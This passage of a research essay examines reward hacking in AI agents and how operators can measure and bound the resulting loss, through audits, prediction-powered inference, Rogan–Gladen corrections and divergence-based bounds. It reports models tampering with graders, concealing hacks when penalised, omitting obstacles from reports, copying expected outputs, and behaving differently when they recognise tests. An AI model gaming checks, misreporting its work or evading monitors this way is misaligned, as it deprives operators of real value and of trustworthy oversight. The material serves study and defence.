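### What it costs to train against an exploit

*Steering RL Training* compares ways of stopping a model from learning a hack. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let it replace the function that graded its answers. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training, 79% of its answers were wrong but used the flaw to pass. In another 14%, it tampered with the grading but also solved the problem correctly. Counting all attempts would give 93%, although the operator would have lost nothing on the 14% that were correct.

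The researchers then added a monitor to the training process to flag hacks. In some runs, they penalized flagged answers by as much as they rewarded correct ones. In others, they screened out flagged answers so the model wouldn't learn from them. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. To the researchers' surprise, both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw.

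Nobody has a perfect monitor for real work, so the researchers also simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time. Penalties still reduced hacking more than screening did, but they did more harm to the model's coding, partly because hacks are rare at first. If 0.09% of answers are hacks and a monitor is wrong 10% of the time, more than 99% of the answers it flags are honest. The researchers think a model trained with the 70% monitor learned to associate the penalty with innocent parts of its code.

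A short calculation shows why some hacking can survive these penalties. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and a flag cost 1 point, and let the monitor be right with probability a. A hack then earns 1 − a on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − (1 − a). Hacking pays better whenever

p < 2(1 − a).

When the monitor is imperfect, the penalty leaves the model with an incentive to cheat on the hardest problems. With a 90% monitor, these are the problems it solves less than 20% of the time, and with a 70% monitor, less than 60% of the time. A larger penalty would remove the incentive (1.25 points is enough for the 90% monitor), but honest answers would then lose more when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

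A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity instead of its answers, did much better than this calculation would suggest. It was right only about 80% of the time during training with penalties, but the model didn't learn the hack in any run. With the simulated 90% monitor, hacking averaged 15%, and the model learned the hack in one run. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that precedes hacking. If so, its penalties may have discouraged the tendency to hack as well as individual hacks, whereas the selection argument assumes that penalties don't affect that tendency.

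Screening gave the opposite result. Even when a perfect monitor was used to remove every successful hack, attempts to tamper with the grading increased, because those that came with correct answers still earned rewards. This is a small example of the selection argument, since training removed the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect while a related behaviour spread.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training and drops that instruction when the model is in use. It gave modest protection but somewhat reduced coding performance, and results varied widely between runs. Penalising detected hacks can teach a model to conceal them.

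These results come from one small model, one flaw and three runs of each method. The flaw was also easy to define, because the researchers could check every answer against the full set of tests. A developer has no such check for a research report, so would have to use a less accurate monitor on the work where exploits are hardest to see.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A model can have a cheating rate of zero and still be likely to cheat later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its behaviour looked correct as long as the coin stayed there.

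Language models could have a similar problem if they learn to pursue a favourable judgement from the grader instead of the intended goal. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Two models could therefore have the same low rate of detected cheating on well-graded tests but cause very different losses on work where the grader makes mistakes.

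Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers train a model further on synthetic documents that make it believe the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want, then measure how often the model does what each party prefers. For example, the documents might say that graders favour long reports, while the user asks for a short one. If the model starts writing long reports, it is following the grader.

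The researchers applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities, to examine the tendency at different stages of training. The method could reveal a risk that a count of hacks would miss. But it depends on the model adopting the beliefs in the documents, and o3 is old by late 2026. The method would also measure only a tendency, so an operator would still need to know how often its own graders are wrong and how much it loses from those mistakes.

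### Will the loss shrink?

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that within a year the behaviour he described, such as overselling work and stopping early, would be greatly reduced or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to usefulness. He gave a probability of about 45% that it would be almost completely eliminated. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones, so a new model that handled his April tasks honestly would not be enough to confirm them.

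Commercial pressure supports the optimistic forecast, because customers dislike unfinished work and these problems also slow the developers' own research. Some measured rates have already fallen fast. On CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 cheated 48.8% of the time with Anthropic's own agent software, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated only about 11% of the time. These figures exclude flattery, which CheatBench scores differently. The rate fell from 100% to zero in creative writing and from 95% to zero in knowledge work, but only from 87.5% to 62% in mathematical research.

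Greater capability alone is a less certain remedy. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench, but direct counts of cheating don't show the same trend. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted opportunities. NIST, the US standards agency, describes experiments in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

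These findings can all be true. A stronger model needs to cheat less often on a task of fixed difficulty because it can do more of the work, but it is also better at finding a shortcut when it can't do the work. If operators give stronger models harder tasks, the need to cheat may not fall much.

Greenblatt also thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where even experts often disagree. He is less confident about tasks that are quite hard to check, and expects subtler versions of the problem even on easier ones. He doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix problems that customers can't easily notice or measure.

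His optimistic and pessimistic forecasts are compatible, and the operator's loss would then depend on what work it delegates. Suppose, as in the comparison of safety and capabilities research, that hacking destroys 10% of the value of checkable work and 60% of the value of hard-to-check work. A firm whose work is 20% hard to check then loses 20% of the value overall. If the loss on checkable work falls to 1%, the overall loss falls to 12.8%. But if this success persuades the firm to raise the hard-to-check share from 20% to 35%, the overall loss rises to 21.7%, even though no model has become worse at anything. (The firm might still gain, if the extra work is worth more than it would have had otherwise.)

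The evidence since April is mixed in the way Greenblatt expected. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test, was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A count of hacks may never include such an omission, but the operator loses a warning about which results to check.

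The same report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, as thezvi notes, so a low rate of cheating in tests could be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. In CheatBench, however, agents that voiced a suspicion that the test concerned their honesty cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This is some evidence that suspecting a test does not by itself make agents cheat less. But agents may have been more likely to voice suspicion in the runs where the bait was most obvious, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

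## How can an operator measure the loss in a deployed system?

A published cheating rate comes from someone else's tasks, so an operator who wants to know the loss on its own work has to measure it there. Experts can't examine everything, but they can examine a random sample, and the operator can use their verdicts to correct the score that covers all the work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as value, and name the alternative.
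2. Draw a random sample of finished tasks.
3. Have experts judge the sample without seeing the score.
4. Use their verdicts to correct the score.
5. Find out how much of the gap comes from exploits.

Suppose the firm now gives its agents 10,000 programming tasks a month. An AI judge passes 92% of them. The firm counts a task as a success if an expert would accept the program after examining it thoroughly. A success is worth $100 and a failure is worth nothing. The firm could use the previous model instead.

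### Auditing 400 tasks

The firm picks 400 of the month's finished tasks at random and pays experts to audit them. The experts run each program and compare it with its specification. They don't see the judge's verdict, because it could influence theirs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases labellers towards agreeing with it.

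| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 308 | 60 | 368 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The judge overstates the success rate by (60 − 4)/400, or 14 percentage points, so the estimated success rate is 92% − 14% = 78%. The month's work is worth $920,000 based on the judge's score and $780,000 based on the audit, an overstatement of $140,000.

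The judge and the experts agree on 84% of the tasks, but almost all their disagreements go the same way. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that with 84% agreement, the judge's pass rate can still be up to 16 percentage points too high or too low.

To calculate a loss from the overstatement, the firm also has to audit the previous model's work. If that model's true success rate is 80%, the new model loses the firm $20,000 a month, but if it is 70%, the firm gains $80,000 a month.

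### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements:

estimate = (judge's pass rate on all N tasks) − (average of judge minus expert on the n audited tasks).

Here a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The 95% interval is

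estimate ± 1.96 × √(s²_gap/n + s²_judge/N),

where s²_gap is the variance of the difference between judge and expert, and s²_judge is the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the firm's audit, s²_gap is 64/400 − 0.14² = 0.1404 and s²_judge is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. The interval is therefore 78% ± 3.7 points, or about 74% to 82%.

The method works with any judge, however it operates and however good it is, provided that the audited tasks are a random sample of the same kind of work and the judge is independent of the experts' labels. If the firm rewrote the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with the experts on these 400 tasks, the gap on those tasks would shrink more than the gap on the other 9,600, and the firm would need a new sample.

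*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the method and found its intervals valid. An earlier method for the same purpose gave valid results only under very strong assumptions.

### When does the judge add precision?

If the firm ignored the judge and used only the experts' 312 passes out of 400, it would also get 78%, with an interval of ± 4.1 points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts narrow the interval by less than half a point on each side. The firm could get the same precision by auditing 79 more tasks.

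The judge adds so little because its disagreements with the experts vary nearly as much as the experts' verdicts do (a variance of 0.1404 compared with 0.1716). Suppose a better judge passes 80% of the tasks, and the experts disagree with it on only 12 of the 400 audited tasks, ten that it passed and two that it failed. The interval is then ± 1.9 points, and the firm would need about 1,900 audits to get the same interval from experts alone.

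A bad judge can make things worse. If it wrongly passed 60 tasks and wrongly failed 40, the interval would be ± 4.9 points, wider than with no judge. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

estimate = (experts' pass rate) + λ × (judge's pass rate on all tasks − judge's pass rate on audited tasks).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the firm is about 0.68, which narrows the interval slightly, to ± 3.6 points.

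Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would barely help. It can multiply the effective number of audits by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Here ρ is 0.47, so 400 audits can count as at most about 511.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the system it is judging, this multiplier can't exceed 2. Many operators are in that position because they use the same model or an older one as the judge. In the paper's experiments, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when a state-of-the-art model judged much weaker ones.

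An operator with a mediocre judge can therefore estimate the average success rate almost as well using experts alone. The judge is still useful for picking out individual tasks to examine.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published a way in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses two measures of the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of good work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. Then

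true success rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The firm's judge has a sensitivity of 308/312, or 98.7%, but a specificity of 28/88, or 31.8%. The formula gives (0.920 + 0.318 − 1)/(0.987 + 0.318 − 1) = 0.78, the same estimate as before. But the interval is about 70% to 86%, nearly twice as wide as with experts alone, because the formula divides by 0.305, which more than triples the effect of any error in the measured rates.

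This holds beyond the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the audited tasks are chosen at random.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for when that condition fails. Suppose next month's tasks are harder and the true success rate falls to 60%, but the judge is as easy to fool as before. Its pass rate then falls only to 86.5%. Subtracting last month's 14-point gap gives 72.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 60%, though with an interval from 47% to 73%.

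Even so, the correction is often less precise than a new audit. Lee and colleagues derive a formula showing that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to beat experts alone, and about 88.5% if the true success rate is 78%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

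### Why old error rates are unsafe

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the amount of bad work changes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Reward hacking can change those rates, because training a system against a judge teaches it to produce bad work that the judge passes.

Suppose the firm's true success rate stays at 78%, but a new version of the agents gets 80% of its failures past the judge, up from 68%. The judge's pass rate rises from 92% to 94.6%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 86.5%, which is 8.5 points too high. Subtracting the old 14-point gap from the new pass rate would also give too high a figure, but by only 2.6 points.

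*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this kind of failure with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores made Gemma look 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with an interval from 19 to 49 points that excluded the actual difference.

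The judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means the judge can't tell good answers from bad. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before comparing them. The comparison can still be wrong when J seems similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two were almost equally accurate and the data didn't clearly show a difference in J, but the shared correction still produced a difference of 8.9 points.

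With separate labels for each model, *PPI++* correctly placed Gemma ahead in biology, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8. If a judge is this inaccurate, the operator should probably spend the money on experts.

The correction sometimes gives an impossible result, which is easy to notice. The corrected rate exceeds 100% whenever the judge's pass rate is higher than its measured sensitivity, as happened with 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026). *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three examples of one kind of error on a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

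If an automated judge reports no defects, the correction formula cannot give a positive estimate of how many there are, whatever error rates the operator assumes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work from customer-facing agents in which the judge reported none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed.

The correction works better when the judge is accurate and the interval accounts for uncertainty about that accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, and the interval allowed for uncertainty in both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes setting limits on the judge's error rates in advance and finding the success rate that best fits the data within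 those limits. An operator using any of these methods still needs new labels when the system changes.

### Rare and costly faults

The success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose ten of the firm's 10,000 programs each contain a fault that corrupts customer records and costs $50,000. Together the faults would cost $500,000, or $50 a task, which would cancel most of the $780,000 that the successes are worth.

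A simple random sample of 400 tasks has a 66% chance of containing none of the ten. The firm would then estimate their cost at zero, although it could still put an upper limit on how common they are. If the sample contained exactly one, the estimate would be $125 a task, two and a half times the true figure.

The firm can find costly faults more reliably if it knows where they are likely. Suppose 500 of the tasks involve customer records, and all ten costly faults are among them. If the firm audits 200 of those 500 and 200 of the other 9,500, the chance of finding no costly fault falls from 66% to less than 1%.

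The firm then has to reweight the results, because customer-record tasks make up a larger share of the sample than of the month's work. Each audited customer-record task represents 500/200 = 2.5 tasks, and each other audited task represents 9,500/200 = 47.5. If the experts find four faults in the customer-record tasks, each costing $50,000, the estimated total is 4 × 2.5 × $50,000 = $500,000, or $50 a task. Without the weights, the firm would divide $200,000 by 400 and get $500 a task, which is ten times too high.

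| | Simple random sample | Half from customer-record tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no costly fault | 66% | 0.6% |
| Standard error of their cost, per task | $77 | $19 |
| Interval for the success rate (experts alone) | ± 4.1 points | ± 5.5 points |

The firm gets a better estimate of costly faults, but its estimate of the success rate is less precise because it audits fewer ordinary tasks. The better estimate also depends on guessing correctly where the faults are. If five of the ten faults were in ordinary tasks, the audit would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of those five, so it would usually miss half the cost.

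Testing a judge involves the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 deployed outputs are defective, so a proportional sample of 100 contains two. If the judge misses one of them, its measured detection rate falls by 50 percentage points. An evaluator could collect 40 defective outputs to measure detection properly, but would then have to reweight the results to match the deployed defect rate before estimating the judge's overall performance.

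### How much of the gap comes from exploits?

The $140,000 overstatement reflects every reason the judge passed work that the experts failed. The judge might have made many of the same mistakes when grading a model that had never trained against it. Wahi suggests subtracting the reference policy's gap to isolate the part that further training or selection added.

Suppose the judge passed 80% of the reference model's work and the experts passed 70%, a gap of 10 points. The new model's gap is 14 points, an increase of 4. That increase probably understates how much more often bad work gets past the judge, because the new model produces less bad work. The judge passed a third of the reference model's failures and passes about two-thirds of the new model's. If it still passed only a third, the gap would be about 6 points, so the judge's higher pass rate on failures accounts for about 8 of the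 14 points.

Neither figure shows how much value the exploits cost. For that, the firm needs to know what the same model would have done without them, which it can sometimes find out by closing a loophole and running the tasks again. Suppose the agents could read a folder of expected outputs, and many of the 60 wrongly passed programs simply copied from it. The firm reruns those 60 tasks twice, once with the folder and once without:

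| Rerun of the 60 tasks | Programs the experts now accept |
|---|---|
| With the folder | 6 |
| Without the folder | 20 |

The six successes with the folder in place indicate how often a second attempt works by luck. Removing the folder adds another 14 successes, which is 3.5% of the audited tasks, or $35,000 a month. This loss, measured against the same model without that exploit, is a quarter of the overstatement. In most of the remaining cases, the agent couldn't do the task or had found another exploit, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

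The firm should also rerun some tasks that the experts accepted, because agents may have used the folder legitimately to check their work, in which case removing it would cause some new failures. The same doubt applies to an example that NIST cites, in which Scale AI found models searching online for the answers to benchmark questions. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. The drop shows how much the scores depended on the site, but some of what the models read there might have been legitimate help.

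### Comparing the alternatives directly

An audit of the previous model's old work may be a poor comparison, because the tasks could have become harder since then. The firm can avoid this by assigning each new task at random to the old or new model and auditing the work of both. Any difference in realised value beyond what chance would produce is then the gain or loss from switching, and the firm can measure it without knowing what exploits exist.

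Detecting a small difference between models takes many audits. If the true success rates were 82% and 78%, the firm would need to audit about 1,570 tasks for each model, or 3,140 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could instead give both models the same tasks and compare the results task by task. If one model succeeded and the other failed on 12% of the tasks, about 580 tasks would be enough, which would require 1,160 audits.

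Comparing AI with no AI works the same way, except that a person can't do a task twice without learning from the first attempt. METR made this comparison in its trial of early-2025 tools. The firm should count the time people spend instructing the agents and reviewing their work as part of the AI's cost.

Randomisation gives a fair comparison only if the firm can trust how it measures the outcome. If it compared the judge's scores, it would learn which model scores higher, which may not be the one that does better work. The two groups also have to stay separate, because Vaid found that agents copy exploits from shared code. An exploit from the new model could therefore lower the quality of the old model's work and hide the difference between them. The firm could reduce this risk by assigning each project to a single model, but it would then need more tasks because results within a project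 tend to be alike.

A short trial will also miss rare faults, for the same reason a small audit does, and it can't detect harm that takes a year to appear.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some failures show up in ordinary records. An operator could count how often people undo an agent's change, reopen a finished task or repair the code. These figures cover all of the agent's work and cost little to collect. It is also harder for an agent to fool a program's users for months than to fool a judge once.

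Counts of undone changes miss faults that nobody notices, and they can include sound work that people undid because their plans changed. New systems also look better than they should, because their faults have had less time to surface. The operator should therefore compare tasks of the same age, for example by counting only the changes that people undid within 90 days of the work.

These outcomes may take longer to appear than a model stays in use. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) propose estimating long-term outcomes from earlier ones. The analyst uses older data to learn how several early outcomes together predict the long-term one, then applies that prediction to a new experiment. In a job-training experiment in California, they used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

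The method assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early ones, and that the early outcomes predict the long-term one in the same way as before. Reward hacking directly threatens both assumptions. Suppose 90% of human-written programs that pass review still work a year later. Agents' programs pass review just as often, but only 75% of those that pass still work after a year, because training has taught the agents to satisfy reviewers. An index based on review results would miss the entire 15-point loss.

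The firm could make the index safer by including early outcomes that nobody trains or selects on, such as hours of repair in the first month. It could also check the prediction against the first tasks to reach a year old. If the prediction is too high for those tasks, it is probably too high for newer ones too.

### Planted tasks

The firm can also mix in tasks whose correct answers it already knows, so that it can grade the agents' work exactly without paying an expert to examine each result. Some of these tasks can contain a deliberate loophole, as in *BAITBENCH*. Others can have no honest solution, so any pass must come from an exploit.

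Planted tasks can also test the judge and the experts. If the firm slips 50 programs with known faults into the audit and the experts accept ten of them, it learns that the experts miss about a fifth of faults like those.

But planted tasks with known answers can reveal only the kinds of fault that the operator has already thought of. They are also likely to be simpler and tidier than real tasks, so the failure rate on them may not carry over to real work. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise these tasks. An operator can use planted tasks to find weaknesses, but needs a random sample of real work to estimate the loss those weaknesses cause.

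### When experts disagree

All the corrections treat the experts' verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is optimistic for work that is hard to check.

Even random mistakes by experts bias the audited success rate. If each expert misjudges 5% of good work and 5% of bad work, an audited success rate of 78% corresponds to a true rate of about 81%. More audits would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove the bias. METR dealt with a similar problem when it adjusted for its maintainers' noisy verdicts.

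To estimate how often experts make random mistakes, the firm could have two of them audit some of the same tasks independently. Two experts who were each wrong 5% of the time would disagree on about 9.5% of tasks. But if both miss the same subtle exploit, they will agree, and the firm will mistake their agreement for accuracy. Known faults can reveal part of this problem if they resemble the ones the experts are missing.

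Some disagreements have no right answer, such as whether a memo's argument is strong enough. In these cases, the firm could report the success rate under both a strict and a lenient standard. If the new model beats the alternative under both, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

### When auditors read the system's own account

An expert who reads the agent's confident summary first may check the work less carefully. If this led the experts to accept 20 of the 60 programs they would otherwise have failed, the measured gap would fall from 14 points to 9, and the success rate would appear to be 83%.

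AI judges also rely heavily on what an agent writes about its work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded agent runs, some of which exploit the task's checker. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, judges detected 82% of the hacks when they could read everything, but 44% when the researchers removed the agent's messages and left only its actions.

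The full records also included the instruction that told the agent to hack, which explains part of that fall. When judges saw a cleaned-up version of the agent's reasoning without that instruction, they detected 62%. The agent's account therefore seems to contain real evidence, and hiding it completely would make some exploits harder to find. But a monitor that depends on this account will be less reliable if the account is dishonest.

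The firm can get the benefits of reviewing a program both with and without the agent's report by having experts work in two stages. They first examine the program without the report and record a verdict. Then they read the report and may change their verdict, giving a reason. If they often change from fail to pass without finding new evidence in the program, the report is probably persuading them. If they change from pass to fail, it is helping them find problems they missed.

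### When the system behaves differently under test

If the firm chooses which tasks to audit only after the agents have completed them, an agent can't tell from a task whether an expert will examine it. An agent that worked honestly whenever an audit was possible would then have to work honestly on every task in the pool the firm samples from.

The protection doesn't extend to kinds of work that the firm never audits. A firm that audits only programming tasks learns nothing about how its agents handle email, and an agent might behave worse wherever it has reason to think nobody checks. Planted tasks and trials before deployment lack this protection entirely. The firm could compare the failure rate on planted tasks with the rate on audited real tasks of similar difficulty. A much lower rate on the planted tasks would suggest that the agents recognise them, although it might also mean that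 the firm misjudged the difficulty.

### When the audit becomes part of the proxy

The firm will reasonably want to use the 400 expert verdicts it paid for to improve the agents, but those verdicts then become part of the score that shapes the system. The faults that remain will tend to be the ones these experts miss, as happens when developers train away exploits, so a later audit by the same experts could show progress that isn't real.

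Audits are also subject to the winner's curse, even without any training. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of the agents' instructions, all with a true success rate of 78%, and audits 400 tasks for each. The highest audit score will average about 82%, 4 points above the true rate.

Wahi distinguishes between adaptation to a fixed evaluator and co-adaptation, in which people repair the evaluator and the system then adapts to the repair. An operator who improves the evaluator after every audit is dealing with co-adaptation, and can't assume that the last measured gap still holds.

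The firm can protect its measurement by dividing the audits in two. It might use 200 verdicts to improve the agents and the judge, and keep the other 200 for measurement only. Different experts should judge the second group where possible, and the firm should draw new tasks for them after each change. With 200 audits instead of 400, the interval calculated from expert verdicts alone widens from ± 4.1 points to ± 5.7. Even the reserved group loses some independence over time if the firm keeps only the changes that score well on it.

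## Can the loss be bounded in advance?

An audit measures the loss after a system has done the work. Before relying on a system, an operator can limit the possible loss by controlling how far training or selection moves it from a reference policy whose errors the operator has already checked. The theory is precise, but the resulting limits are often too loose to use. A cruder approach that needs fewer assumptions is to limit the loss from any one fault and audit enough work to limit how often faults occur.

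### How far can the average error rise?

Let an output's error be its proxy score minus its value. The reference policy produces output x with probability π₀(x), and the optimised system produces it with probability π(x). The chi-squared divergence measures how much the two differ:

χ² = Σ π₀(x) · (π(x)/π₀(x) − 1)².

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) takes the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the reference policy's outputs. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. If a system always does something the reference policy does one time in a hundred, χ² is 99, while the KL divergence is only 4.6. Chi-squared therefore gives much more weight than KL to a large increase in a rare behaviour.

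The rise in average error equals the average, over the reference policy's outputs, of (ratio − 1) × (error − average error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't exceed the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

average error under π ≤ average error under π₀ + √(χ² × variance of the error under π₀).

In the earlier example, 1% of outputs were worthless exploits with perfect scores, so the average error was 0.01 and its variance was 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

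| Outputs drawn (n) | χ² is at most | Limit on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 14.3 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 149.3 | 1.23 | 0.95 |

At 300 draws the limit is useless, because no error in this example exceeds 1. But no formula that uses only the divergence and the variance can give a tighter limit, because a system that made exploits more common and changed nothing else about its outputs would reach this limit exactly.

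Wahi gives a similar limit based on KL divergence. The average error can rise by at most M × √(KL/2), where M is the width of the range of possible errors. For best-of-10 in this example, the KL limit is 0.84, the chi-squared limit is 0.21, and the actual rise is 0.09. The KL limit is looser here because it doesn't depend on how rare the errors are.

Chi-squared divergence can also be large when KL divergence is close to zero. In the heavy-tailed example based on Kwa and colleagues' proof, two altered policies raised the score equally, with KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015 but chi-squared divergences of about 100 in both cases. The limit still requires the error to have a finite variance, which the errors in that example don't have.

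### From overstatement to loss

The average error is the overstatement, so this formula doesn't limit the loss by itself. A system could have no overstatement and still be worth less than the reference policy, if its score had fallen too. To limit the loss, the operator also needs the system's proxy score, which is easy to observe:

value of π ≥ proxy score of π − limit on its average error.

The value of best-of-100 is at least 0.996 − 0.708 = 0.288 (it is actually 0.362), so the loss can't exceed the value of the alternative minus 0.288. The loss is at most 0.207 compared with a single draw, worth 0.495, and at most 0.534 compared with best-of-10, worth 0.822. The actual losses are 0.133 and 0.460, respectively. An operator would have to measure the value of each alternative with an audit.

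The same calculation can guarantee a gain. Best-of-10 is worth at least 0.702, so the operator can be sure it beats a single draw. In this example, the guarantee holds for up to 48 draws, though selection actually beats a single draw for up to 68.

The operator also has to estimate the average and variance of the error by auditing the reference policy's outputs. A random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no exploits. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would give a bound of zero on the overstatement, however many outputs the operator drew. The operator should therefore use the highest variance consistent with the sample.

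### Guarantees from a correlated proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee that doesn't require the proxy and the value to share a scale. It uses r, the correlation between the two on the reference policy's behaviour. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, their theorem is

gain in value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

For a given divergence, the proxy can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the system achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This threshold is 44% when r is 0.9 and 87% when r is 0.5. In the example, r is 0.94, so the threshold is 34%. Best-of-10 achieves 69% of the maximum, but best-of-100 achieves only about 25%.

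The theorem assumes that the system only does things the reference policy sometimes does. The operator also has to know r, which requires trusted judgements of a sample of the reference policy's work.

When a system acts over many steps, it matters which kind of divergence from the reference policy the operator limits. RLHF normally penalises differences in the system's choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the system reaches each situation and what it does there. In one of their simulations, a policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin, and the proxy gives priority to reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can stay close to the reference policy's choices but push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee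 an improvement in value.

| Training method in the insulin simulation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on choices | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

These results come from the penalty strengths that gave the best true reward, which an operator couldn't identify in advance. The researchers also had to estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that this network was trained too little to give accurate estimates. As a result, some policies still entered situations that the reference policy rarely or never reached. A guarantee calculated from such an estimate could be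 wrong.

Liu and colleagues train the system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If G is the gain in the proxy, they show that

gain in value ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

This bound is the exact worst case when the operator knows only r and the divergence, so it is never looser than the earlier theorem's. But the difference can be small. In the example, the new bound raises the guaranteed gain for best-of-10 from 0.22 to 0.24 and leaves the maximum loss for best-of-100 at about 0.21.

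Across their test environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained by the earlier method. This is some evidence that the training works, but the worst case was also what they trained for. They chose r by trying several values and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for insulin. But the true correlation depends on the proxy, and the guarantee can fail if that correlation is lower than the chosen r.

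The method also can't limit the loss in situations that the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation there could be anything. The researchers left runs where a policy entered such situations out of the worst-case results and reported separately how often they occurred. An operator would need to check both figures.

### Stopping before the value falls

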